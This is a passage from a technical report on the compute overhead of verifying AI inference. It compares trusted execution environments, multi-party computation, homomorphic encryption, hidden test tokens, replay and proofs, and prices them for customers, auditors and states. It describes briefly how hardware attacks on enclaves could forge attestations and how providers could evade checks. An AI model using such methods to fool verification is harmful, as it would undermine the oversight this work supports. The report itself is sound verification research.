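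The table gives every figure as extra GPU time because the sources calculate their percentages differently. Asad and Grunseid report lost throughput, and a 39% loss means the same work takes 64% more GPU time. Wang and colleagues describe their 17.7% and 21.1% as drops in throughput, but calculated the percentages relative to the slower, confidential runs, so they already represent extra GPU time.

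| Source | GPUs | Model | Conditions | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models | Range reported | 4–9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 21% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | Unmodified SGLang, batches of 16–64 | 52–64% |
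| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | Batches of 16–64 | 1.7–2.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Adapted SGLang, batches of 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Batch of 32 | 1.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Batch of 32 | 2.9–3.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5-397B | Prompts of 32,000 tokens | 1.9% |

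The software affects the overhead far more than the size of the model does. Wang and colleagues found a higher overhead for the larger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Mistral-7B. Its steps may have been shorter, so a fixed delay in each step would have taken up a larger share of the time.

### Why communication causes most of the slowdown

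Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's own calculations. The delays come from the encrypted channels around it.

The processor tells the GPU what to do through a stream of small commands. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. Their test of Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM involved about 185 commands per decode step:

**185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds**

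An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds at a batch size of 8, so the commands alone added about 50%. A larger batch does more work per step, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time. The server can also record a whole sequence of commands and have the GPU replay it as one. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, this reduced the duration from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

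Copying new tokens from the GPU causes another delay. Servers normally start the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the data must pass through an encrypted buffer, and unmodified SGLang waits for the copy to finish. In the Qwen3-8B test, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed almost all of this loss.

Encryption also slows large transfers, which ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without it. The slowdown matters mostly when the server loads a model, because the weights stay on the GPU afterward.

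When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the results they exchange, which reduces the bandwidth between them by 10–18%. Most of the delay occurs during prefill, when they exchange results for the whole prompt. On eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 1,024 prompt tokens and 256 output tokens, but only about 3% with 2,048 output tokens. The average OpenRouter request has nine times as many prompt tokens as output tokens, so 3% is probably too low for typical traffic. Using fewer GPUs reduces the overhead; four GPUs had about half as much as eight and delivered 94% as many tokens per second.

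Large providers may face a further slowdown that nobody has measured. Many run prefill and decode on separate servers and move data directly between their GPUs over the network. Confidential mode blocks these direct transfers, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

### Trust in the chips and the building

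Users of this technology have to trust the chip makers, which design the hardware and control the keys behind its signatures. The software in the virtual machine also has to be trustworthy, because it fully controls how the GPU is set up. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, cites many flaws that researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

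Physical attacks are the most serious problem for verification. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets using a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the processor always encrypting the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. Only a hardware change can fix this weakness. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, also lists BadRAM, a related attack presented in 2025. An attacker who used this kind of attack to extract the key that signs attestations could forge them.

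*TEE Anchor* notes that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the machine is safer in a guarded cloud data centre. This helps a customer who worries about intruders, but not a verifier who suspects the provider, because the provider employs the guards. The threat model in *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of AI models, excludes physical attacks and swapped GPUs. A verifier who can't exclude them needs safeguards such as tamper-proof enclosures and inspections, which would probably cost more than the slowdown.

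### Splitting the data between servers

Multi-party computation doesn't require protected hardware. Suppose a customer wants two servers to add 23 and 41 without either server learning either number. The customer splits each number into two shares, one of them random, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of every result.

| | Server A | Server B | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 23 | 68 | 55 | 23 |
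| Shares of 41 | 90 | 51 | 41 |
| Each server adds its shares | 58 | 06 | 64 |

Each server receives only numbers that look random, but their results combine to the right answer. Multiplying by a public number is just as easy. To multiply 23 by 3, server A turns 68 into 04 and server B turns 55 into 65, which combine to 69. If a model's weights are public, the servers can therefore do most of its matrix multiplications without communicating.

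Multiplying or comparing two hidden numbers is harder, and a language model does this constantly in its attention and other non-linear steps. The servers have to exchange data and use keys prepared in advance. SIGMA, a two-server system designed for GPUs, handles these steps with function secret sharing. *FuseFSS* (2026) still treated SIGMA as the state of the art for this technique.

The servers must not collude, because anyone who has both shares can read the prompt. Most systems assume the servers are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can. A customer who wants to know whether a provider cheated can't rely on that assumption.

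### Hiding test questions in the prompt

Pal and colleagues found a way to use secrecy itself for verification. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, they describe a protocol in which the customer hides a few test tokens among the real ones:

1. A trusted party runs the declared model on many short token sequences and publishes the resulting logits.
2. The customer picks one sequence, usually of three tokens, and inserts its tokens at random positions in the prompt.
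3. The customer adjusts the attention settings so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't influence each other.
4. The servers process everything without being able to read any of it.
5. The customer compares the logits for the test tokens with the published ones.

The servers don't know which tokens are tests, so running the whole prompt through a model that needs less computation would also change the test results. Even small changes to the model measurably change the logits. Rounding produced distances of at most 10.9 between the logits of honest runs, while one further training step produced a distance of at least 471, and 8-bit quantization at least 3,499. Three extra tokens add 2.3% to the computation for a 128-token prompt, and much less for a long one.

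The protocol can fail to detect skipped tokens if the servers can tell where each token's data is, as they can in multi-party computation. A server that skips one of 103 tokens has a 97% chance of avoiding all three tests. Pal and colleagues therefore add a secret noise pattern, one of 100, to the real tokens. A small program later recovers the pattern from the model's output at each position, which shows that the servers processed that token. A server that skips a token has only a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

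This second protocol is not yet reliable. The program recovers the pattern about 99% of the time, and the customer accepts the answer only if the program succeeds at every position. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider's 128-token answer would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). The errors may well be correlated, because the same noise goes into every token, but the paper doesn't report how often whole answers pass.

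#### The 15-fold speed-up

Using SIGMA, the second protocol took 22.1 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B after a 131-token prompt. Pal and colleagues measured 369.7 seconds for zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system, and describe their protocol as about 15 times faster. However, its guarantee is weaker than zkLLM's because it depends on statistical tests and on servers that don't collude.

The speed-up also disappears for longer answers. The comparison assumes that zkLLM makes a new proof for every output token, but one proof can cover the whole finished text. SIGMA took 2,260 seconds (about 38 minutes) to generate 100 tokens, while the slowest zkLLM timing given earlier was about 25 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens. The speed-up therefore applies mainly to tasks with very short outputs, such as classification. However, SIGMA hides the prompt from the servers, which a proof alone doesn't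 do.

SIGMA is far slower than ordinary inference. By Cankaya's formula, processing 131 tokens takes about 1.8 trillion operations, which an A100 running at 40% of its theoretical maximum would finish in about 15 milliseconds. SIGMA takes 22.1 seconds, about 1,500 times as long, and occupies two servers, so its overhead is roughly 3,000-fold.

### Faster protocols for open-weight models

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a two-server protocol that is 11–14 times faster than SIGMA and also lets the customer verify the answer. The protocol is secure even if the servers behave dishonestly, as long as they don't collude. It works with Llama 2-70B, and the customer needs 179 megabytes of storage instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally.

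Each server does no more computation than ordinary inference requires. But if both process the full model, the overhead ratio is still about 1, or 100%, because an ordinary service would use only one server. The customer also relies on verification data that the model's owner publishes with the weights. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) states that whoever sets up this data must not collude with the server that does the computation.

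Merbaum and colleagues need only one server. Their system, which is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, has the customer's device do the non-linear steps and send only the matrix multiplications to the server. To hide the number 23, the device could add a random mask of 55 and send 78. The server multiplies 78 by the public weight 3 to get 234 and returns the last two digits, 34. The mask contributed 165 to the product, or 65 in two digits. The device subtracts 65 from 34 and adds 100 because the result is negative, which gives 69, the product of 23 and 3. The device can work out the 65 with little computation because it builds its masks from data prepared in advance.

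The device also checks every multiplication. The system first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions, so the device can almost certainly find it by checking a few positions at random. Without the code, recomputing a few random values could easily miss a single error. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, masking and checking took the device 7.3 milliseconds, while doing the multiplication would have taken it 135 milliseconds.

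If the prompt doesn't need to be secret, verification alone works over an ordinary internet connection. Using Merbaum and colleagues' method, a laptop received and checked 7–15 tokens per second from a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, with almost no extra work for the server. The method requires public weights, and the customer has to store a large amount of prepared data, which they describe as a key bottleneck. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but for the same model it needs nearly a minute of H100 time to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

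Hiding the prompt requires a round trip between the two machines for each matrix multiplication, so they need a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues suggest that a GPU in a trusted execution environment could pass the heavy computation to untrusted GPUs in the same data centre. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted GPU spent 19–27 milliseconds on each token, excluding mask preparation. The trusted GPU's work adds to the overhead ratio even though the untrusted GPU does nothing extra.

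### Homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption, the customer sends one encrypted prompt to one server and receives an encrypted answer. The server never has the key. Recent systems for language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. According to *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the server can add these numbers, multiply them, and rotate their positions. The results are approximate, but language models tolerate some rounding.

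One reason this is slow is that the ciphertexts are large. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses settings for a standard benchmark under which a ciphertext can take up more than 20 megabytes and hold 32,768 values. That is about 700 bytes per value, compared with 2 bytes in an ordinary model.

Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further calculation. When little is left, the server has to restore it with an operation called bootstrapping. Encrypted inference requires many bootstraps, and a single one took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, several times as long as an ordinary pass of a short prompt through an 8-billion-parameter model.

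Matrix multiplication is also awkward in CKKS, which has no direct operation for it, so the server has to build it from rotations and additions (Shokri and Tsoutsos, *Terrazzo*, 2026). A newer scheme has a direct operation, but a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small models.

Functions such as the exponential in softmax have to be replaced by polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. A simple approximation is

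**e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6**

This gives 2.67 instead of 2.72 at x = 1, but −12.3 instead of 0.007 at x = −5. Real systems use better polynomials, but a wider range of inputs always requires more terms and multiplications. Language models occasionally produce very large internal values, so in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) rearrange the model's calculations to keep these values small.

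#### The fastest results so far

| System | Model | GPUs | Encrypted prompt tokens | Time to process the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAI (2025) | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 8 | 225 seconds |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 128 | 295 seconds |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 128 | 134 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 128, after 3,968 public ones | 85 seconds |
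| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 128 | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 128 | 21.6 seconds |

In their slides, Park and colleagues report an even faster time of 15 seconds on eight RTX 5090s, then one second per output token. In their paper, they had reported 33 seconds per output token on older GPUs. The average OpenRouter answer of 600 tokens would take ten minutes at one second per token and five and a half hours at 33 seconds.

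Spreading the work over more GPUs reduces the delay but increases the total computation. You et al. processed the prompt in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, or 202 GPU-seconds in total for the eight. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical maximum would need about 5 milliseconds for the same tokens without encryption. The encrypted computation therefore takes around 18,000 times as much GPU time on one GPU and 39,000 times as much on eight. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) also put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran an unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted.

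Sampling can't reduce this overhead, because every confidential prompt has to be encrypted, whereas a provider can deter cheating by proving only one answer in 10,000.

#### Secrecy without proof

A server that can't read the data can still do the wrong calculation. If a customer sends an encrypted 23 and asks the server to multiply it by 3, the server could multiply it by 2. The customer would decrypt the result without any error and get 46 instead of 69. Similarly, a provider could run a smaller model or leave out layers. Published systems often assume that this doesn't happen. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), for example, assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which does the agreed calculation but may try to learn about the data.

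The simplest remedy is to hide test tokens in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues propose. This adds little to the encrypted computation but gives only statistical evidence. A verifier with the model's weights could replay the computation on the same ciphertexts without learning the prompt, but each replay would take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary inference. A zero-knowledge proof would be slower still, because it would have to cover the much larger encrypted computation.

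Content classifiers face a similar obstacle. Under homomorphic encryption, a classifier's verdict would be encrypted too, and only the customer could decrypt it.

### How the methods compare

The overheads below are for the whole service, with 1 meaning 100%. Those for SIGMA and homomorphic encryption are the estimates above.

| Method | Who sees the plain text | Who must be trusted | Overhead ratio | Largest model shown |
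|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The attested software | Chip makers, authors of the software, and whoever has physical access | About 0.02–0.2, or up to 0.64 with unadapted software | 397 billion parameters |
| SIGMA with Pal and colleagues' checks | The customer | Two servers not to collude, and the party that prepares the tests | About 3,000 | 7 billion |
| Two-server protocol by Gupta and colleagues | The customer | Two servers not to collude, and the party that prepares the verification data | About 1 if both servers run the full model, plus the customer's work | 70 billion |
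| Masking by Merbaum and colleagues | The customer's device or a trusted GPU | Nobody else, if the customer checks the prepared data | Almost none for the server, plus the work of the device or trusted GPU | 72 billion with a hidden prompt, 400 billion without |
| Homomorphic encryption | The customer | Nobody for secrecy, but the server for correct results unless the customer adds a check | About 18,000–39,000 | 8 billion |

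## How faster inference changes the cost of checking it

The overhead ratio is the compute used for checking divided by the compute the monitored model uses anyway. Providers keep reducing the compute their models use, so the ratio can rise even when a check takes no more compute than before.

Suppose a request takes 100 units of GPU time to serve, 50 to replay and 7,200 to prove. The provider then installs software that runs the model twice as fast, so serving takes 50 units. The verifier can use the same software, so a replay takes 25 units, still half as much as serving. The proof system has its own software, so a proof still takes 7,200 units, which is now 144 times as much as serving, up from 72.

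If traffic stays the same, a budget of 1% of compute now covers half as many proofs. But if the provider uses the freed GPUs to serve twice as many requests, 1% of its compute covers as many proofs as before, so the chance of detecting a given rate of misreporting also stays the same.

### What the 13-fold fall in prices measures

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% per quarter (Roodman, *The plunging price of thought*, 2026). The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fell 7–10-fold a year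 for games and 16–19-fold for maths. They fall fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later.

Most of the fall in the price of a given capability comes from new models, which reach the same score with less computation or sell at a lower price. The fall therefore does not imply that a proof's overhead will rise from 72 to 936 times within a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while models that stayed on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a faster fall of 70% a year for a given capability, but only 14% for existing models. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11%.

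Prices are weak evidence of how much faster serving software has become, though, because a provider can speed up its software, keep its price the same and earn more. Competition and better hardware also affect prices, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates both from gains in algorithmic efficiency. Running the same model on old and new software is a more direct test. In the SGLang comparison described earlier, the newer software ran deterministic inference 1.76 times as fast. A gain of that size would raise a proof's overhead from 72 to 127 times.

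The source of the saving affects each check differently. The table shows what happens if serving gets ten times cheaper, either because a model with a tenth of the active parameters can do the job or because new software runs the old model ten times as fast.

| Check | Overhead before | Model a tenth the size | Software ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1% of requests | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
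| Proof of one request | 72 times | About 72 times | 720 times |
| Separate classifier with 3.6 billion active parameters | 3.6% | 36% | 3.6% |

A smaller model takes less computation to run, and its inference takes less computation to prove, so the proof's overhead relative to inference hardly changes. A classifier that monitors the model runs on ordinary serving software, so it speeds up when that software does. If only the monitored model shrinks, however, the classifier makes up a larger share of the total computation.

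Proof systems are also getting faster. By the earlier estimate, better methods made FlashProve 20 to 30 times as fast as zkLLM in two and a half years, a speedup of more than threefold per year. This compares only two systems, but it suggests that proving has recently sped up faster than inference.

Replay doesn't always speed up as much as serving either, because it uses only prefill and so doesn't benefit from faster decode. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of publications, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, but its 8-bit computing capacity only 2.6-fold. The inference figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more for decode. If the additional factor of 1.8 came entirely from faster decode, the earlier request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens would take 533 units to serve instead of 750. A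 replay would still take 375 units, or 70% as much as serving, up from 50%.

### Prompt caching

A model computes keys and values for each token in a text and uses them to process later tokens. A server can cache these keys and values. If the next request begins with the same text, the server skips that part of the prefill.

Agents, which call models and tools in a loop, benefit most because they resend the whole conversation every turn. In the benchmarks used in *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026), prompts could reach 100,000 tokens, but each turn typically added only 1,000 to 2,500.

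Consider an illustrative turn with 50,000 prompt tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and 500 output tokens. As before, decoding a token takes 1 unit and prefilling one takes 0.25:

- **Serving:** 2,500 × 0.25 + 500 = 1,125 units
- **Replay from scratch:** 50,500 × 0.25 = 12,625 units

The replay takes about 11 times as much compute as serving did, so replaying 1% of such turns adds about 11% to the compute. Without caching, serving would have taken 13,000 units, the ratio would have been 0.97, and replaying 1% of turns would have added about 1%.

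A cached share of 95% is realistic for coding agents. *TraceLab* (2026) found that Claude and Codex agents took about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 99.3% for one deployment of Claude Code. The share drops when a user takes a break, because servers delete old entries. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab data that the share averages 70% after a pause of 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. The table applies these shares to the same turn.

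| Situation | Prompt tokens from the cache | Units to serve | Replay relative to serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 0% | 13,000 | 0.97 |
| After a pause of over an hour | 17% | 10,875 | 1.2 |
| After a pause of 5–15 minutes | 70% | 4,250 | 3.0 |
| The example | 95% | 1,125 | 11 |
| The Claude Code deployment | 99.3% | 588 | 21 |

Totals from real sessions give even higher ratios. The TraceLab sessions contained 54.9 billion prompt tokens, of which 52.56 billion came from the cache, and 187 million output tokens. Replaying every step from scratch would take about 18 times as much compute as serving the sessions. For the Claude Code deployment, whose prompts averaged 480,000 tokens, the ratio would be about 80. The ratio may be much lower for other traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a production system in which most requests reused either nearly all of their prompt or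 almost none of it.

#### Replaying the whole conversation

The verifier can avoid most of the extra work by replaying a whole conversation in one pass. Suppose the example is the last of 20 turns, and each turn added 2,500 tokens to the prompt, including the previous answer, and produced 500 output tokens. Serving the conversation took 20 × 1,125 = 22,500 units. The final prompt contains all the earlier prompts and answers, so a single pass over the 50,500 tokens gives the model's predictions for every answer. The verifier now checks 20 turns instead of one with the same 12,625 units, and the ratio of checking to serving work falls from 11 to 0.56. For the TraceLab sessions, it would fall from 18 to about 0.8 if the agents never changed or removed earlier text.

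As with batches, the verifier has to sample enough conversations, not just enough turns. Replaying 160 of these conversations would check 3,200 turns, but if all the misreported turns were in 0.1% of conversations, the verifier would have only a 15% chance of finding one.

The verifier also needs a separate pass for each version of the history if the agent rewrites it, for example by summarising old turns to save space. Similarly, *EfficientAgent* (2026) notes that a change early in the text prevents the server from reusing the cache for anything after it, even if the later text stays the same.

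Caching also complicates exact replay, because cached values contain the rounding errors of the request that first computed them. To match every bit, the verifier would need the batch sizes from those earlier requests too, unless the provider used batch-invariant kernels.

Proofs take more compute relative to serving for the same reason that replays do. If FlashProve could handle 50,500 tokens at 72 times the compute of a prefill, proving the example turn would take about 800 times as much compute as serving it. Using one proof for the whole conversation would lower this ratio to about 40.

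#### Costs the example leaves out

The example assumes that cached tokens use no resources, but they take up memory. Jaiswal and colleagues calculate that the cache for 50,000 tokens takes up 4.6 gibibytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so an H100 has room for only about six caches of this size alongside the model. Servers move the rest to slower storage. *VeriCache* (2026) gives a time of about five seconds to load the cache back for 100,000 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, which can be as long as recomputing the values.

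*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* cites discounts of up to 90% on cached tokens, which suggest a rough correction. If a cached token took a tenth as much computation as a prefilled one, serving the example turn would take about 2,300 units and the ratio would be 5.5 instead of 11. The example also ignores the extra attention work that long texts require in both phases.

### Quantised models

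Quantisation speeds up decoding because the GPU reads less data for each token. Weights stored in 4 bits take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit weights. A provider that declares the quantised version is being honest, and the verifier can replay answers with the same weights and the same savings in computing resources. Cankaya's list of records for an exact replay already includes the exact weights and the software that unpacks them.

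A verifier who has only the 16-bit original needs a wide tolerance, which can hide other changes. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, the average Token-DiFR score before clipping was 0.05 for 4-bit weights and 0.01 for an 8-bit cache. A threshold that accepted the declared 4-bit weights would therefore also accept an undeclared 8-bit cache. With a matching reference, Token-DiFR typically detected the 8-bit cache within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

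Quantisation can remove the need for a tolerance if the model calculates only with integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit the format. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an inference engine that works this way. FlashProve also generates proofs for an integer model, so a provider that served the same model to customers could in principle use both exact replay and proofs.

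### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the large model rejects a token, the server discards it and every proposed token after it. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that the speed-up depends on the acceptance rate, the share of proposed tokens that pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speed-up at two to three times.

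This reduces the verifier's advantage, because the provider now also processes several output tokens at once. If decoding took half as much GPU time, the request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens would take 500 units to serve. A replay would still take 375 units, which is 75% of the serving time instead of 50%. If decoding took a third as much GPU time, the replay would take 90% of the serving time. These figures probably overstate the effect on a busy server, where the draft model and the discarded tokens take up GPU time that other requests could use.

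The extra record needed depends on how the server accepts proposed tokens. Rinberg and colleagues describe a strict rule that keeps a proposed token only if the large model would have generated that token. The output is then the same as without speculative decoding, apart from rounding differences, so Token-DiFR needs no new information.

A more common rule accepts proposed tokens with a certain probability, chosen so that the output still follows the large model's distribution. Here, the token also depends on the draft model. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record how it produced each token:

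- it accepted the draft model's proposal,
- it rejected the proposal and drew a replacement, or
- it accepted the whole proposal and added one more token from the large model.

This takes two bits per output token, or about 50 gigabytes a day for all of OpenRouter's answers. The verifier has to run both models over the text, but the draft model is usually small. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the method, so its effect on detection is unknown. For an exact replay with ordinary kernels, the provider would also have to record how many tokens it checked in each step, because that number changes the shape of the computation.

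Some servers accept any token the draft model proposes if the large model assigns it a high enough probability. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this can leave more room for hidden information, because more tokens count as valid. Checking the draft model's choices as well could reduce that room.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. This reduces the arithmetic as much for the verifier as for the provider, but the verifier still needs enough memory to hold all the experts. A verifier running only a few checks can therefore need far more hardware than the arithmetic alone would require.

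The choice of experts also makes honest runs differ more. In each layer, a router scores the experts and picks the best few. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the choice. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to 2 and 8 in another. From then on, the two runs use different weights.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by generating answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then processing the same text in Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two copies of the same inference engine should disagree less often.

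This probably explains much of the weaker detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Activation-DiFR needed about 4 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B, but 16 to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mismatched GPUs. Some models also limit how many tokens an expert can take from a batch, so another user's request can change which expert a token goes to.

The provider can record the experts it used, and the verifier can then use the same ones. When Ma and colleagues did this for training, the divergence between the two programs' predictions fell by half, almost to the level of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Large disagreements about a token's probability became a tenth as common. This should help a verifier too, but Ma and colleagues didn't test detection.

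The verifier shouldn't accept the recorded choices without checking them, or a dishonest provider could pick whichever experts suited it. It can compute the router's scores itself and accept a recorded expert that differs from its own result only if the scores were almost tied.

The record is also large. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. Each choice takes 7 bits, so the record takes 336 bytes per token, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC. At two trillion tokens a day, that would be about 670 terabytes daily. SGLang can already return the expert choices with the generated text, and the server can store them with the prompt cache to avoid computing them again.

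The slowdown depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) reports that recording and reusing the choices lengthened each training step by 32% in one system and by 1.9% in another, which moved the data in the background. These figures are for training, and serving could slow down less because the provider only has to record the choices. But even a 2% slowdown on all traffic would add four times as much compute as replaying 1% of requests in the earlier example.

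### Checking at quiet hours

A check can cost much less than its share of the compute suggests, because many checks can wait until GPUs are idle. A provider needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and some of them are idle at other times. It has already paid for these GPUs, so using them for checks mainly adds to its electricity bill.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs and uses 60% of their time to serve customers. That is 14,400 GPU-hours a day, which leaves 9,600 idle. If proving a request takes 72 times as much compute as serving it, proving 1 request in 1,000 would take 1,037 GPU-hours a day, or 7.2% of the compute used for serving. If the proofs run on idle GPUs and electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a fully used GPU, they would add less than 0.5% to the provider's total costs.

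Proofs suit this arrangement particularly well because the verifier doesn't have to trust the GPUs that produce them. Replay needs hardware that the verifier trusts, so it usually can't run on the provider's idle servers. The verifier can still spread replay over the whole day to avoid buying hardware for peak traffic. In this example, an overhead of 0.5% comes to 72 GPU-hours a day, which three GPUs could handle running around the clock.

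Some systems already allow delayed checks. In EigenAI, by Alves and colleagues, a result stands provisionally for a fixed period, during which anyone can request a full re-run or a check by a few randomly chosen verifiers, which takes less computation. But when a classifier has to stop dangerous answers, its result must be checked before an answer is released.

Idle GPUs may also have other uses. Zhu notes that customers can pay less than the list price for batch jobs, which the provider can run when it has room. If such jobs or the provider's own research would fill the quiet hours, checking costs the provider the value of the work it displaces. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so large providers may have little capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

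## Which uses are affordable at which overhead

A check is worth running if someone values the guarantee more than the computing it uses. A bank that wants to keep its clients' files secret may accept a 10% larger bill, while a vendor that competes on price may refuse a 1% increase. Two governments negotiating a pause in AI development might accept a larger overhead than either, if their only alternative is to switch the data centres off.

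### A budget for 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs, all busy with inference. Rental prices differ by chip and contract, so the table uses a round $3 per GPU-hour, or about $2.6 billion a year for the whole site. The dollar amounts scale in proportion to that price.

| Overhead | Extra GPUs | Extra rental per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | $13 million | Replaying 1% of requests |
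| 10% | 10,000 | $263 million | Confidential mode or repeatable kernels for all traffic, at mid-range slowdowns |
| 72 times | 7.2 million | $189 billion | Proving every answer |

At 0.5%, the provider can absorb the cost or raise its prices by half a percent. Customers gain some assurance, and the provider gets an early warning of faults in its own servers. Verification would probably take less than 0.5% of a site's GPUs, because few companies use a whole site to serve customers. In the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 19% of compute serves customers and 7% is idle. On a 100,000-GPU site divided this way, replaying 1% of customers' requests would take 95 GPUs, far fewer than the 7,000 that would be idle anyway.

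An overhead of 10% is harder to include in the price without customers noticing. When chips are scarce, the provider also loses more than the rental cost of 10,000 GPUs, because it gives up whatever it would have sold or researched using them. A vendor that adopted such a check when its competitors did not would be at a disadvantage, so it needs customers who will pay for the guarantee, as hospitals and banks might for confidential inference, or a rule that imposes the same overhead on its competitors.

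Nobody can prove every answer at 72 times the compute, because the 7.2 million GPUs required are more than twice Google's estimated stock in late 2025. But a single proof is cheap. Working in batches, FlashProve takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time per 1,024-token request, or 0.8 cents at $3 an hour. Answer tokens fill only about a third of each request, so proving the million-token search for software flaws mentioned earlier would take about seven GPU-hours, or $21. A provider could sell proofs to those who need them and leave other answers unproven.

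### Three uses compared

The people who want verification differ in how much cheating they expect and how much the provider will let them see.

| | Customer checks a vendor | Auditor checks an AI company | States check each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee needed | The vendor doesn't routinely serve a cheaper or faulty version | Customers get the model that evaluators tested | No site trains or runs prohibited models |
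| Methods that fit | Replay, black-box tests, fingerprints | Replay, attestation, sampled proofs | Network taps, replay in a sealed room, power sensors, bandwidth limits, chip tracking |
| Tolerable delay | Days or weeks | Days for an audit, hours for security | Days or weeks, if the records survive |
| Overhead likely to be acceptable | Well under 1% | About 1%, or up to 10% for confidential data | Under 10%, ideally under 1% |
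| Status in late 2026 | In use | Attestation on sale, proofs at the prototype stage | Designs and early prototypes |

### Customers and vendors of open-weight models

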